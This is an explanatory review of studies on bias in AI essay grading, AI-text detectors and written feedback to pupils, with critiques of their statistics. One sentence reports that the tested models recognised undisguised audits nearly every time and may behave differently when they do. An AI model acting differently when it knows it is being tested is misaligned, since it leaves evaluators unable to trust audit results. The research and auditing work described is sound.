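Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) followed up with *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, a study of whether a biased model makes students' writing more biased. They had 231 people write peer reviews of business plans. Fifty-two were students in a university class who got advice from an older kind of program. The other 179 took part online and all reviewed the same plan, for a ski instruction business. Some of these online participants wrote without help, and the rest saw suggestions for their next sentence from GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

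The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on an extended set of 11,925 student reviews. The model's embeddings linked male names with careers and female names with family, with an effect size of 1.57. This paper used the original scale from −2 to 2, but the earlier study rescaled its scores, so 1.57 is not directly comparable with that study's 0.61. If the rescaling halved the scores, 0.61 would correspond to about 1.2 on the original scale.

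The bias did not show up in what GPT-2 wrote. To score the suggestions and the finished reviews, the researchers compared how often each word appeared near male words and near female words, and took the logarithm of the ratio. Zero means no difference. The suggestions from all three models scored within 0.0001 of zero. The students' reviews varied more, but the groups did not differ reliably:

| Help with writing | Participants | Average score | Standard deviation |
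|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.065 | 0.487 |
| GPT-2 | 50 | −0.099 | 0.486 |
| GPT-3 | 44 | 0.115 | 0.570 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45 | −0.058 | 0.592 |

Wambsganss and colleagues are optimistic about using such tools in class, and the result counts against the idea that a biased embedding always leads to biased text. But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the GPT-2 group and the group without help only if the true difference was at least about 0.3, or 60% of a standard deviation.

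Gender bias also had few chances to appear in this task. The online participants' reviews averaged just under 300 words, of which only four to six were gendered. The researchers acknowledge that a case about medicine might have turned out differently, since German has separate words for male and female doctors. The study covered only adults and only gender, and its models are several generations old, so it is a poor guide to how a 13-year-old would respond to suggestions for a story about her family.

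More importantly for a tutor, the study measured what the suggestions and reviews contained, but did not compare how the models treated different learners. A model could write neutral sentences and still give girls simpler suggestions than boys, which only a paired test would reveal.

Even two association tests on the same model can disagree. When the researchers put the names and attributes into short sentences and compared the embeddings of whole sentences, GPT-2's effect size for careers and family fell from 1.57 to 0.02. A score that depends so much on whether the test uses words or sentences can hardly predict how the model will mark an essay, so the tool's behaviour is worth testing even when the score is low.

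### Testing each stage separately

A company should test the base model, the student data and the adapted model separately, because a good result for one doesn't guarantee good results for the others. In the German studies, a model became more biased against foreign names after training on apparently neutral reviews, and a model with strongly biased embeddings wrote neutral suggestions.

The company can use the same paired test on both models. A base model may not follow an instruction to mark an essay, but a tester can add "Mark out of 10:" after the essay and compare the probabilities each model gives to the possible marks. Using the same measure for both avoids the mismatch that muddled the earlier results.

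To check the student data, the company should count how many essays come from each group and in which dialects, since old biases are most likely to survive for groups that are missing. It should also have a second teacher mark a sample without knowing who wrote the essays. If the original marks are lower for Southgate pupils and the blind marks are not, the model will learn the difference as if it were part of good marking.

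The adapted model needs a new test each time the vendor retrains it or changes its instructions. A school can usually access only this final version. The vendor's assurance that the base model passed a bias check, or that the training essays were balanced, cannot replace a test of how the tool responds to the school's own pupils.

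## Marks, awards and accusations of AI use

Marks are easier to test for bias than comments, because a tester can subtract one mark from another. Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, which administers the SAT college admission test, had GPT-4o mark 13,121 argumentative essays by US pupils in grades 8 to 12. Expert readers had already marked the essays from 1 to 6, and GPT-4o used the same marking guide. Neither the readers nor the model had information about the pupils' race beyond any hints in the essays.

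The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, published results from a June 2024 draft of the study. The readers gave an average mark of 3.7, and GPT-4o gave 2.8. GPT-4o marked Asian American pupils about 1.1 points lower than the readers did (3.2 against 4.3), and it marked white, Black and Hispanic pupils about 0.9 points lower in each group. Johnson and Zhang thought the extra penalty for Asian American pupils was not very large but too large to ignore, and they did not know its cause. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with newer models.

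### Why strong writers lost more points

Some or all of the extra penalty may come from how GPT-4o used the scale. It gave a 6 to only three essays, while the human readers gave a 6 to 732. A rule that ignores race could produce all of the extra penalty, because Asian American pupils had the highest human marks. For example, if GPT-4o's mark were always two-thirds of the human mark plus a third of a point, a 1 would stay a 1, but a 6 would fall to 4.3. A group with a human average of 3.7 would then average 2.8, and a group with 4.3 would average 3.2, which match the reported figures. The Learning Agency's *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores* also describes a model that gave too many marks near the average, and reports little demographic bias overall.

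The same rule makes the equal losses of the other groups less reassuring, since it takes fewer points from groups with lower human marks. *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts* (Badola, Zhang and Li, 2026) reports human averages for 10,874 essays from another part of the same collection: 3.10 for white pupils, 2.80 for Hispanic pupils and 2.58 for Black pupils. If the essays that GPT-4o marked followed this pattern, the rule would take nearly 0.2 points less from Black pupils than from white pupils, so an equal loss of 0.9 could hide a penalty for Black pupils. Comparing pupils from different groups who received the same human mark would be a better test than comparing group averages.

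Other automated graders have favoured Asian and Asian American writers. According to The Hechinger Report, an older ETS program called e-rater tended to inflate the marks of TOEFL candidates from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, perhaps because it did not detect that some memorised paragraphs were off topic. In *Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses*, Zhang, Badola and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate small model for each of seven essay topics. These models gave Asian and Pacific Islander pupils clearly higher marks than the human readers did, though the test for each topic can have included at most a few dozen of these pupils' essays. Adding essays written by GPT-4 or GPT-4o to the training data reduced the gap.

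When Badola and colleagues trained one small model on all seven topics, it overmarked every group by 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found similar errors for Asian and non-Asian writers, and for younger and older ones, in all the models it tested except OLMo 2, though some models showed differences of up to 5% on two of the five kinds of writing task. These mixed results make it hard to attribute the ETS gap to one stereotype that all models absorb from web text.

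### Are human marks a fair standard?

All these studies compare a model's marks with those of human readers. Suppose readers give a group h points more than its essays deserve, and the model gives it m points more. The studies can measure only the difference, h − m. If Asian American pupils lose an extra 0.2 points, the model may be marking them 0.2 points too low, or the readers may have marked them 0.2 points too high.

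The test would not detect a bias that readers and the model share. If both take half a point off essays in African American Language, h and m are both −0.5 and the difference is zero, so the model passes even though the pupils lose half a point. This is a particular risk with graders fine-tuned on human marks. The even results that Badola and colleagues found could come from a fair grader or from one that reproduces unfair human marking.

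The readers were fairly consistent. Zhang and colleagues cite a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.745 between two readers of the same essay. This statistic is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and it counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. But two readers trained on the same guide can agree because they share a prejudice. Human marks are therefore a reasonable standard for testing whether a model adds bias to a school's existing marking, but not for testing whether that marking was fair.

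Human marks can also be too coarse to check a model's scores against. Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays and ran it on the 12,100 TOEFL essays that Gururangan and colleagues had used to test the GPT-3 filter. The public data give the human marks for these essays only as low, medium or high bands. Within the medium band, the model scored speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish an average of 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. It moved 52% of the European group's low-band essays to a higher band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's.

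The mix of languages in the fine-tuning data does not explain the gap. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost the same number of training essays, 56 and 52, yet the model marked Korean speakers below the average for their band and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed suggests that the model may react to features of a first language that should not affect the mark, or that the European essays may be better than others in the same band.

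Gayed's own figures give some support to the second explanation. German speakers had the largest share of essays in the high band (61%) and the most generous marks within each band, while Japanese speakers had the smallest share (17%) and were tied for the harshest marks. Across all 11 languages, the correlation between the two measures is 0.94. We would expect this pattern if groups with stronger writers also have more essays near the top of each band. Bias is still possible, because the human readers who assigned the bands may have reacted to the same features as the model.

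GPT-4o's errors in marking school essays also varied with the writer's first language. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, had it mark 5,592 essays from grades 6 to 12 on a six-point scale and, in separate sessions, guess whether each writer was a native speaker of English. When it guessed correctly, its marks were off by 0.21 points more for non-native speakers than for native speakers. When it did not, its errors were slightly smaller for non-native speakers.

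This does not show that recognising a non-native speaker caused the larger errors. The guess and the mark came from different sessions, and the writers whom GPT-4o recognised may have had the most unusual English, which is harder to mark. GPT-4o guessed correctly about 82% of the time, but always answering "native" would have been correct for 90% of the writers. Differences by gender were mostly too small to distinguish from chance, and Yang and colleagues cite an earlier test of GPT-4 that found no significant bias by gender or first language.

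Results for younger pupils are similarly mild. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three language models with a traditional scoring program on 541 essays from grades 3 and 4. Both approaches gave English language learners marks that differed from human marks, but the traditional program had larger gaps overall. Replacing a traditional program with a language model may therefore reduce bias, even if it does not remove it.

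### The same answer in a different style

A paired test avoids the problem of the human standard, because the same answer should get the same mark. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 20 questions each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote every answer in three ways:

- with spelling, punctuation and grammar errors
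- in informal language, with slang and contractions
- in phrasing typical of non-native speakers, such as "2x is becoming 8"

The content was meant to stay the same. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 marked the originals and the rewritten versions from 1 to 10. Their instructions were to judge only whether the content was correct and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. On essays, both models took off points anyway:

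| Style of the rewritten essay | Average loss, Llama 3.3 | Average loss, Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics, Qwen took off 0.40 points for non-native phrasing, the only loss too large to be explained by chance. Llama took off 0.35 points for informal language, but this varied so much between answers that it could be due to chance. In programming, the losses were close to zero.

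The effect sizes for essays run from 0.64 to 4.25, which is very large by the usual standards. Like the effect sizes for paired tweets, they are relative to the spread within pairs, so a small loss on nearly every essay produces a large effect size. Qwen's effect size for non-native phrasing was 2.92, which is what results when 18 essays lose one point and two lose nothing. The points lost better reflect what a pupil would notice, and almost two points out of ten is a large loss.

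Jadhav and colleagues conclude that essay marking is more prone to this bias than mathematics marking because it requires more judgement. That is plausible, but the mathematics test could hardly have detected a bias, because all the answers were correct and the models gave most of them nearly full marks. Half-right solutions would be a harder test, because the grader has to decide how much the pupil understood.

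The essay result has weaknesses too. The researchers wrote all the answers themselves, and no independent reader confirmed that the informal essays argued as precisely as the originals. A slangy version can easily lose a qualification or a link between two points. The penalty remained even though the prompt said to ignore style. That instruction may have reduced the penalty, but the study did not test a prompt without it.

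The paper attributes the penalty to training text in which informal language often appears in low-quality content. This explanation fits the low scores that the educational filters gave chatty pages, but the experiment did not vary the training data, so preference training could have produced the same penalty. Both models date from 2024 and newer versions exist, although a company can keep an openly released model in a school product for years.

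### Shops and music as clues to background

Pupils also reveal things about themselves in the content of their work. *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the American Educational Research Association, tested whether such details affect marks in mathematics. Eight models each marked two sets of answers 30 times. One set mentioned Whole Foods (an expensive supermarket), a Tesla and violin recitals. The other mentioned Dollar General (a discount chain), a pickup truck and quinceañeras (Latin American celebrations of a girl's fifteenth birthday). Four of the six answers in each set were correct, so both deserved 67%.

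| Model | Difference in marks for the lower-income set | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −10.17 | −3.45 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −2.13 | −0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.00 | +0.26 (could be chance) |
| Claude Haiku 3, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0 | none |

The five models that showed no difference gave full marks to both sets every time, so they missed all the errors and were no use as graders. Their equal marks do not necessarily mean they were fair, because a model that never deducts points cannot deduct them unequally.

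The large effect for Gemini 2.0 Flash should also be read with caution. The model reliably marked this one set lower than the other across thirty repetitions, but it may not do the same with other work. The mention of a quinceañera suggests ethnicity as well as income. In the published example, the answer is also "$23.0" in the Dollar General version but "$23.03" in the Whole Foods version, and deducting marks for the missing digit would be legitimate. A stronger test would use dozens of exercises and change one detail at a time.

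An earlier experiment did change a single word. Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024), in *GenAI is Racist. Period*, gave five models a short passage by an imaginary 7th-grade pupil about preparing to learn. The pupil warms up with classical music in one version and rap in the other. Each model marked each version 50 times on a 100-point scale.

| Model | Classical | Rap | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.72 | 82.52 | 2.20 |
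| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.96 | 77.22 | 1.74 |
| GPT-4o | 84.70 | 83.50 | 1.20 |
| Gemini | 81.43 | 81.02 | 0.41 |
| Claude Opus | 80.96 | 80.84 | 0.12 |

Only the difference for GPT-4 Turbo was statistically significant. All five differences were in the same direction, which would happen by chance about one time in 16. That is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than the piece's title implies. The prompt also asked for "highly personalized feedback", which could lead a model to give weight to the pupil's hobbies. The written comments differed too, and for one model they differed more than the marks did. These models are all old, like those in the shop experiment.

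In an earlier study described by Delikoura and colleagues, Warr used explicit cues. She gave GPT-3.5 identical writing samples with descriptions of 8th-grade pupils who differed in race, social class and type of school, and the marks changed with the descriptions. The marks also depended on the order of the prompts within a conversation, presumably because the model compared each pupil with the previous ones. Teachers who mark with a chatbot can avoid this order effect by starting a new conversation for each essay.

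### Choosing one of two pupils for an award

In *Audit-style framework for evaluating bias in large language models* (2025), Baldwin had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 award a mathematics prize to one of two pupils. Each prompt listed 20 multiple-choice questions from a national grade 4 test and both pupils' answers. The two pupils always had the same total score, so neither deserved the prize more. One pupil had a first name common among Black women, such as Latoya, and the other had a first name common among white women, such as Susan.

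Two pupils with the same total can still look different if one got the harder questions right. Baldwin therefore used every pair of answer sheets four times, swapping which pupil had which sheet and whose name came first. With 125 pairs at each of four score levels, this made 2,000 prompts per model.

GPT-3.5 made a choice in 1,596 cases and picked the pupil with the Black-associated name in 66.5% of them. GPT-4 picked her in 51.3% of its 567 choices, which is consistent with chance. The bias in GPT-3.5 was the opposite of what stereotypes about mathematics would predict, so a test only for discrimination against Black pupils would have missed it. Baldwin suggests that the model may have been overcorrecting for known biases, or may have treated an equal score as a sign of greater talent in a pupil who had faced more obstacles. Neither explanation has been tested. GPT-3.5 almost always withdrew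 its choice when asked to justify it.

The improvement in GPT-4 came with many more refusals. It declined to choose in 72% of cases, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5, and it never chose when both pupils had perfect scores. Declining is the right answer to a tie, but the refusals leave less evidence of how GPT-4 would choose if the rules forced it to. With 567 choices, the true rate could lie between about 47% and 55%, which rules out a bias as large as GPT-3.5's but not a small one. Both models are now obsolete, but the difference between them shows that an audit of one version does not carry over to the next.

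In a larger and more recent test of names, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, varying only the applicant's name. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The method did detect artificial gaps of known size that the researchers had planted in the data to test it. Being listed first helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference they measured, which is why it is important to swap the order, as Baldwin did.

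This null result is reassuring about names, but it did not involve pupils or schoolwork. The models also identified undisguised audits nearly every time, and may behave differently when they do. Results for names do not necessarily apply to other cues either. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

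### Why AI detectors accuse second-language writers

Some schools run pupils' work through a detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote it. A false positive is a human-written text that the detector labels as AI-written. An accusation based on a false positive is hard to disprove because, as *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes, a detector returns only a label and a score, whereas a plagiarism checker can point to the copied source.

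Many early detectors relied on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Language models tend to write words to which they assign high probability, so their text has low perplexity. A person writing in a second language often produces low-perplexity text too, because she knows fewer words and uses simpler sentences. She might write "very happy" where a more fluent writer would put "elated". Suppose the average prediction penalty is 2.3 per token for her essay and 3.0 for a classmate's, which gives perplexities of about 10 and 20. A detector that flags everything below 12 would flag only her essay as AI-written, although both students wrote every word themselves.

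In the best-known study, from 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI detectors on TOEFL essays by Chinese students. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), one detector flagged nearly 98% of these essays as AI-written, while the detectors rarely flagged texts by native speakers. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, reports a false positive rate of more than 50% for the non-native essays.

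The two groups' texts may have differed in more than the writers' first language. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that subject, academic conventions and personal habits can also affect a detector's score. It proposes comparing an author's original text with an edited version, which keeps the writer and the content the same.

Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied to the 2023 study that it had found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. A lot of schoolwork is that short. In the essays that Zhang and colleagues studied, pupils' answers to one of the seven tasks averaged 289 words.

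Later tests gave mixed results. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were less predictable on average than native speakers' essays, the reverse of the English result. Learners' errors may make a text harder for a model to predict even when the vocabulary is simple. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* tested three detectors on research abstracts that people wrote and AI then improved. GPTZero gave non-native authors a higher average AI score than native authors, 45% against 31%, but ZeroGPT and DetectGPT gave them slightly lower scores. Because AI had worked on all these abstracts, the scores are not false accusations, but they show that a gap between the two groups in one detector may not appear in another.

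The best recent detectors seem much more accurate overall. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays from before the release of ChatGPT, nearly all of which must be human work. Both had very low false positive rates when only texts labelled "AI" were counted. GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold when "mixed" labels and less confident results were also counted. The risk to a pupil therefore depends partly on which labels her school treats as proof, and it grows with every essay she hands in.

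A detector with a low overall false positive rate can still have a high rate for a small group. If 5% of a school's pupils are learning English, and a detector wrongly flags 10% of their essays and nobody else's, its overall false positive rate is 0.5%, assuming all pupils write equally often. But an English learner who hands in ten essays has a 65% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if each essay carries the same independent risk. To find this problem, a school would have to run the detector on essays that pupils wrote under supervision and calculate the rate separately for English learners.

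## Written feedback on the same essay for differently described pupils

In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four language models comment on 600 essays by US grade 8 pupils, changing only one sentence about who the pupil was. They compared the comments by counting words.

### Thirteen versions of one instruction

Half the essays were letters to a principal about whether pupils should have to do community service. The other half argued that a face-shaped hill on Mars is natural, not made by aliens. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which is still current.

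Every version of the instruction told the model to act as a middle school English teacher and comment on passages of the essay in a way that would "best address the student's needs". The baseline version added nothing about the pupil, while each of the 12 others added one sentence, such as "The student is Asian" or "The student has a learning disability designation". Every model commented on every essay under all 13 versions, which produced 31,200 sets of comments.

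The researchers compared the feedback for Black, Hispanic and Asian pupils with the feedback for white pupils. They also compared female with male pupils, low achievers with high achievers, and unmotivated with motivated pupils. They compared the feedback for English learners and for pupils with a learning disability against the baseline.

This is a paired test with explicit cues, so any reliable difference must come from the added sentence. The fixed instruction may have made the differences larger, though, because a request to address the pupil's needs, followed by the pupil's race, implies that race affects those needs. The study did not include an instruction to comment only on the essay.

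### From word counts to a z-score

*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) introduced the method to compare the language of US political parties, and showed that simpler comparisons mislead. Ranking words by the difference in their frequency puts common words such as "the" at the top, while ranking them by ratio favours rare ones. In speeches about abortion, for example, the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants.

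Their solution adds imaginary occurrences of each word to both sets of text before comparing them. These additions, called a prior, hardly affect common words but pull the ratios for rare words towards 1. Suppose a word occurs y₁ times among the n₁ words of one set and y₂ times among the n₂ words of the other, and the prior adds a occurrences of it and A words in total to each set. The log-odds ratio is

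δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

and dividing it by its approximate standard error gives the z-score:

z = δ / √[1/(y₁ + a) + 1/(y₂ + a)]

Tan and colleagues based the prior on the combined word counts of the two sets. In an invented example, each set has 50,000 words, and "evidence" occurs 100 times in the feedback for Black pupils and 200 times in that for white pupils. If the prior is simply the combined counts, a is 300 and A is 100,000.

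- The adjusted counts are 400 and 500, each out of 150,000 words.
- The log-odds ratio is ln(400/149,600) − ln(500/149,500), or −0.22.
- The standard error is √(1/400 + 1/500), or 0.067.
- The z-score is −3.3. This is beyond −1.96, the usual 5% threshold, so "evidence" is reliably rarer in the feedback for Black pupils.

If "tidy" occurs three times for Black pupils and never for white pupils, the ratio would be infinite without the prior. With the prior, the adjusted counts are 6 and 3, and the log-odds ratio is 0.69, still larger than for "evidence". But the standard error is 0.71, so the z-score is only 0.98, which is too low to keep the word.

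Tan and colleagues ran this calculation separately for each model and kept words that passed the threshold and occurred at least 30 times. They removed function words and words from the essay topics, kept the remaining words that were significant for more than one model, merged near-synonyms and listed the top 20. Then they read the words in context, because a count can't show whether "polished" was used to praise an essay or to suggest an improvement.

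The z-score treats each word as independent, but a comment that uses "evidence" once is likely to use it again, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the formula gives. Requiring the same result from two models reduces this problem.

### What changed with each description

The table gives some of the words from each list. The last column shows the share of words in the comments that came from the full list of 20 "more common" words, first at baseline and then with the description added. These shares also leave out function words and topic words.

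| Pupil described as | More common | Less common | Share from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low achiever | spelling, error, unclear, please | compelling, nuanced, potential, depth | 10.6% → 13.0% |
| English learner | verb, tense, apostrophe, mistake | evidence, argument, reasoning, counterargument | 4.9% → 8.7% |
| Having a learning disability | great, let's, easier, shorter | analysis, reasoning, argument, vague | 3.3% → 6.6% |
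| Black | great, powerful, our, systemic | evidence, claim, unclear, grammar | 1.0% → 2.9% |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English, vocabulary | evidence, claim, reasoning, counterargument | 1.7% → 3.7% |
| Asian | culture, respect, academic, mindful | evidence, claim, unclear, confusing | 2.4% → 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel, wonderful | specific, explain, data, claim | 6.1% → 6.7% |
| Unmotivated | let's, love, interesting, why | clarity, structure, nuanced, academic | 5.8% → 10.1% |

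Some of the comments were openly stereotyped. GPT-3.5 used the phrase "girls like us" in feedback to a pupil described as a girl. GPT-4o wrote that a pupil described as Asian should capitalise "I" "to show self-respect and attention to detail". When a pupil described as Hispanic wrote vaguely of having other important things to do, GPT-4o suggested family responsibilities as an example. Pupils described as White more often got advice to avoid the first person and give evidence from the article.

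Most of the shifts would be hard to notice in one set of comments. Describing a pupil as Black nearly tripled the share of words from the list, but only from about one word in a hundred to three. Describing a pupil as female changed the share by only about half a percentage point. Some increase was inevitable, because the researchers used the same comments to choose the words and to measure their shares. Even describing the pupil as white raised the share of words from the "Black" list by a third, so mentioning any race seems to bring in some language about identity.

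### More praise and less substantive criticism

Tan and colleagues report two patterns in feedback for pupils described as Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled. Positive feedback bias is extra praise for some groups, and feedback withholding bias is a lack of useful criticism. They named both after research on human evaluators.

Their word lists support this better for some groups than for others. The pattern is clearest for Black pupils, whose feedback used "great", "excellent" and "powerful" more often and "evidence", "claim" and "unclear" less often. The list for Hispanic pupils contains no plain words of praise. English learners got more corrections and fewer comments on their arguments, but no more praise. For unmotivated pupils, "why", "how" and "explain" became more common and "grammatical" and "structure" less common, so the feedback may have criticised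 different things without criticising less.

The paper also says that the models assumed Black pupils had limited English. This is hard to reconcile with its own word list, in which "spelling", "grammar" and "correct" were all less common in feedback to Black pupils than in feedback to white pupils.

Word counts are only indirect evidence about criticism. The researchers did not count critical comments or have teachers rate how useful the feedback was. One comment for a pupil described as Black began "Your personal story is powerful!", followed by a request for more about how those experiences connect with other people. The request is a suggestion for revision, even though it uses none of the usual words for argument.

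The English learners are probably the clearest case of unjustified treatment, since that label is no reason to give a pupil less feedback on reasoning.

### Why kind feedback can harm a pupil

Human teachers show similar patterns. Rutgers University's *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With Too Much Praise?* describes an experiment in which psychologist Kent Harber and colleagues had 113 white teachers comment on a badly written essay. Teachers gave more praise and less criticism if they believed a Black or Latino pupil had written it. They did this for the supposedly Black pupil only if they lacked support from colleagues and administrators, according to the abstract of the paper, *Students' race and teachers' social support affect the positive feedback bias* (2012).

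Praise and criticism can also vary independently. *The feedback withholding bias* (Croft and Schmader, 2012) reports experiments in which people praised white and minority writers equally but criticised the minority writers less. The effect was stronger in people who wanted to avoid prejudice mainly because of how others would see them. Nishen and Kessels (2022) add a more ordinary reason, that teachers soften their private judgements to keep pupils motivated.

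The most direct harm is that a pupil can't fix a weakness nobody mentions. If a tutor tells one pupil that her letter about community service is powerful and tells another that his identical letter needs evidence, only he has a reason to look for some.

Praise can also reveal low expectations. Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014), in *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, argue that praise for mediocre work may confirm a minority pupil's suspicion that the teacher is stereotyping her. They cite laboratory experiments in which African American students responded better to criticism when it came with a statement of high standards and an assurance that they could meet them, but not when it was simply preceded by praise.

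Yeager and colleagues tried this with 44 pupils in grade 7. All of them got their teacher's normal criticism of an essay. A random half also got a note saying that the teacher had high expectations and believed in them, and the others got a neutral note. Among the 22 African American pupils, seven (64%) of those with the encouraging note revised their essays, compared with three (27%) of the others. In a second experiment, such notes improved the quality of final drafts. The results suggest that a teacher can both criticize and encourage, but the experiments did not test excess praise.

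*You did incredibly well!* explains that when two children get the same score and the teacher praises only one, classmates, too, may infer that the praised child had to work harder and is less clever.

Some of the encouragement may still help. Many educators think that acknowledging pupils' identities makes pupils more engaged, according to The Hechinger Report. No pupils read the comments in the experiment by Tan and colleagues, so the comments' effect on learning is inferred from the research on teachers.

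### How stable the results are

Tan and colleagues repeated the analysis with different numbers of essays. On average, about 90% of the top 20 words were significant with 300 essays, and 100% were significant with 600. A school that tried the same method on one class's essays would probably get a much less reliable list.

The topic of the essay mattered more for some descriptions than for others. When the researchers analysed the two topics separately, 63% to 72% of the top words for achievement, learning needs and motivation matched across topics, but only 24% to 38% of those for race and gender did. Many of the words that did not match were near-synonyms. Still, a letter about community service invites remarks about family and leadership that an essay about Mars does not, so the word lists for race and gender may differ for other assignments.

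The researchers also replaced the descriptions with names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily. Feedback for names associated with Black people still contained more words from the "Black" list, and feedback for non-white and non-male names contained slightly more from the "learning disability" and "unmotivated" lists. But these effects were smaller and less consistent than those of the descriptions, and often noisy. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports a similar result. Models asked to describe themselves as members of a group used fewer stereotyped words when the prompt gave a name.

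The evidence on newer models covers only gender. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2025) tested six models' feedback on 600 school essays. In some prompts the researchers told the models that the writer was John at an all-boys school, and in others that she was Emily at an all-girls school. They then used embeddings of the comments to measure how far the feedback shifted in meaning. The effect size was about 1.2 for Llama 3 8B, 0.6 for GPT-4o mini and 0.2 for GPT-5 mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro and two DeepSeek models showed no effect.

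Changing male words to female ones in the essays shifted the feedback of all six models, by 0.26 to 0.29, while the reverse change had no clear effect. This is weaker evidence of bias because the essay itself had changed. The two studies also disagree about tone. Du and colleagues found more controlling language in response to female cues, whereas Tan and colleagues found that "consider" and "may", which leave the choice to the pupil, were more common in feedback for girls.

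### Pretraining or later training

Tan and colleagues think the feedback reflects teachers' habits, because models learn from text that people wrote. "They are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit," Tan told The Hechinger Report. The resemblance makes a human source likely, but it doesn't show how the models acquired the habit. Teachers' comments could have been in the pretraining corpus, or the people who wrote and rated answers in later training could have favoured the same gentle tone. All four models had been through both stages, so the study can't separate the effects of each.

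There are some reasons to doubt that models copied teachers directly. Web pages presumably seldom show a teacher's comments together with the pupil's race. Models also imitate teachers poorly in other ways. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with expert teachers on three university writing courses. The models' mix of comments differed from the teachers', and none adapted to drafts and performance levels as the teachers did. Also, not all human evaluators vary the balance of their feedback by race. In *A randomised trial of the influence of racial stereotype bias*, examiners gave Asian and white medical students the same balance of positive and negative feedback.

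Some of the same words also appear outside teaching. In *Marked Personas*, whose method Tan and colleagues adapted, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) asked models to describe imaginary people. In GPT-3.5's descriptions, "leader" and "powerful" were distinctive only of Black people. Cheng and colleagues suspected that such words came from OpenAI's efforts to reduce bias, but could not separate the effect of those efforts from that of the training text.

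Later evidence supports that suspicion. Hofmann and colleagues found that models produced flattering adjectives after preference training. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research by Wang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models favoured Black and female job applicants, while the effects were much weaker in base models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), all 21 racial biases detected favoured minority candidates and all 22 gender biases favoured women. The paper suggests overcorrection in safety training as one possible reason.

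Reward models may contribute to these differences in feedback. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that leading reward models give higher scores to text that contradicts stereotypes about race and to text that confirms stereotypes about gender. This would fit feedback that calls Black pupils powerful and encourages girls to show empathy, but nobody has tested the connection.

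Pretraining remains a plausible source for other parts of the pattern, such as the link between "Hispanic" and poor English, which no annotator had an obvious reason to reward. The swap experiment by Itzhak and colleagues also traced models' biases more to the base model than to fine-tuning. Researchers could test this directly, because Meta has published the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They could give it an essay, a description of the pupil and the words "Teacher's comment:", then compare its word lists with those of the finished model.

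### Whether a real tool would know

Tan and colleagues argue that the results for race could matter in practice even though teachers are unlikely to type a pupil's race into a feedback tool. Schools increasingly connect such tools to systems that hold pupils' records, and most companies do not disclose what their prompts contain. The argument is strongest for language status, disability and past achievement, which schools have good reasons to record and which are obviously useful for personalising feedback. The descriptions "English learner" and "learning disability" also produced some of the largest shifts, and the lists for needs and achievement were more stable across topics than those for race.

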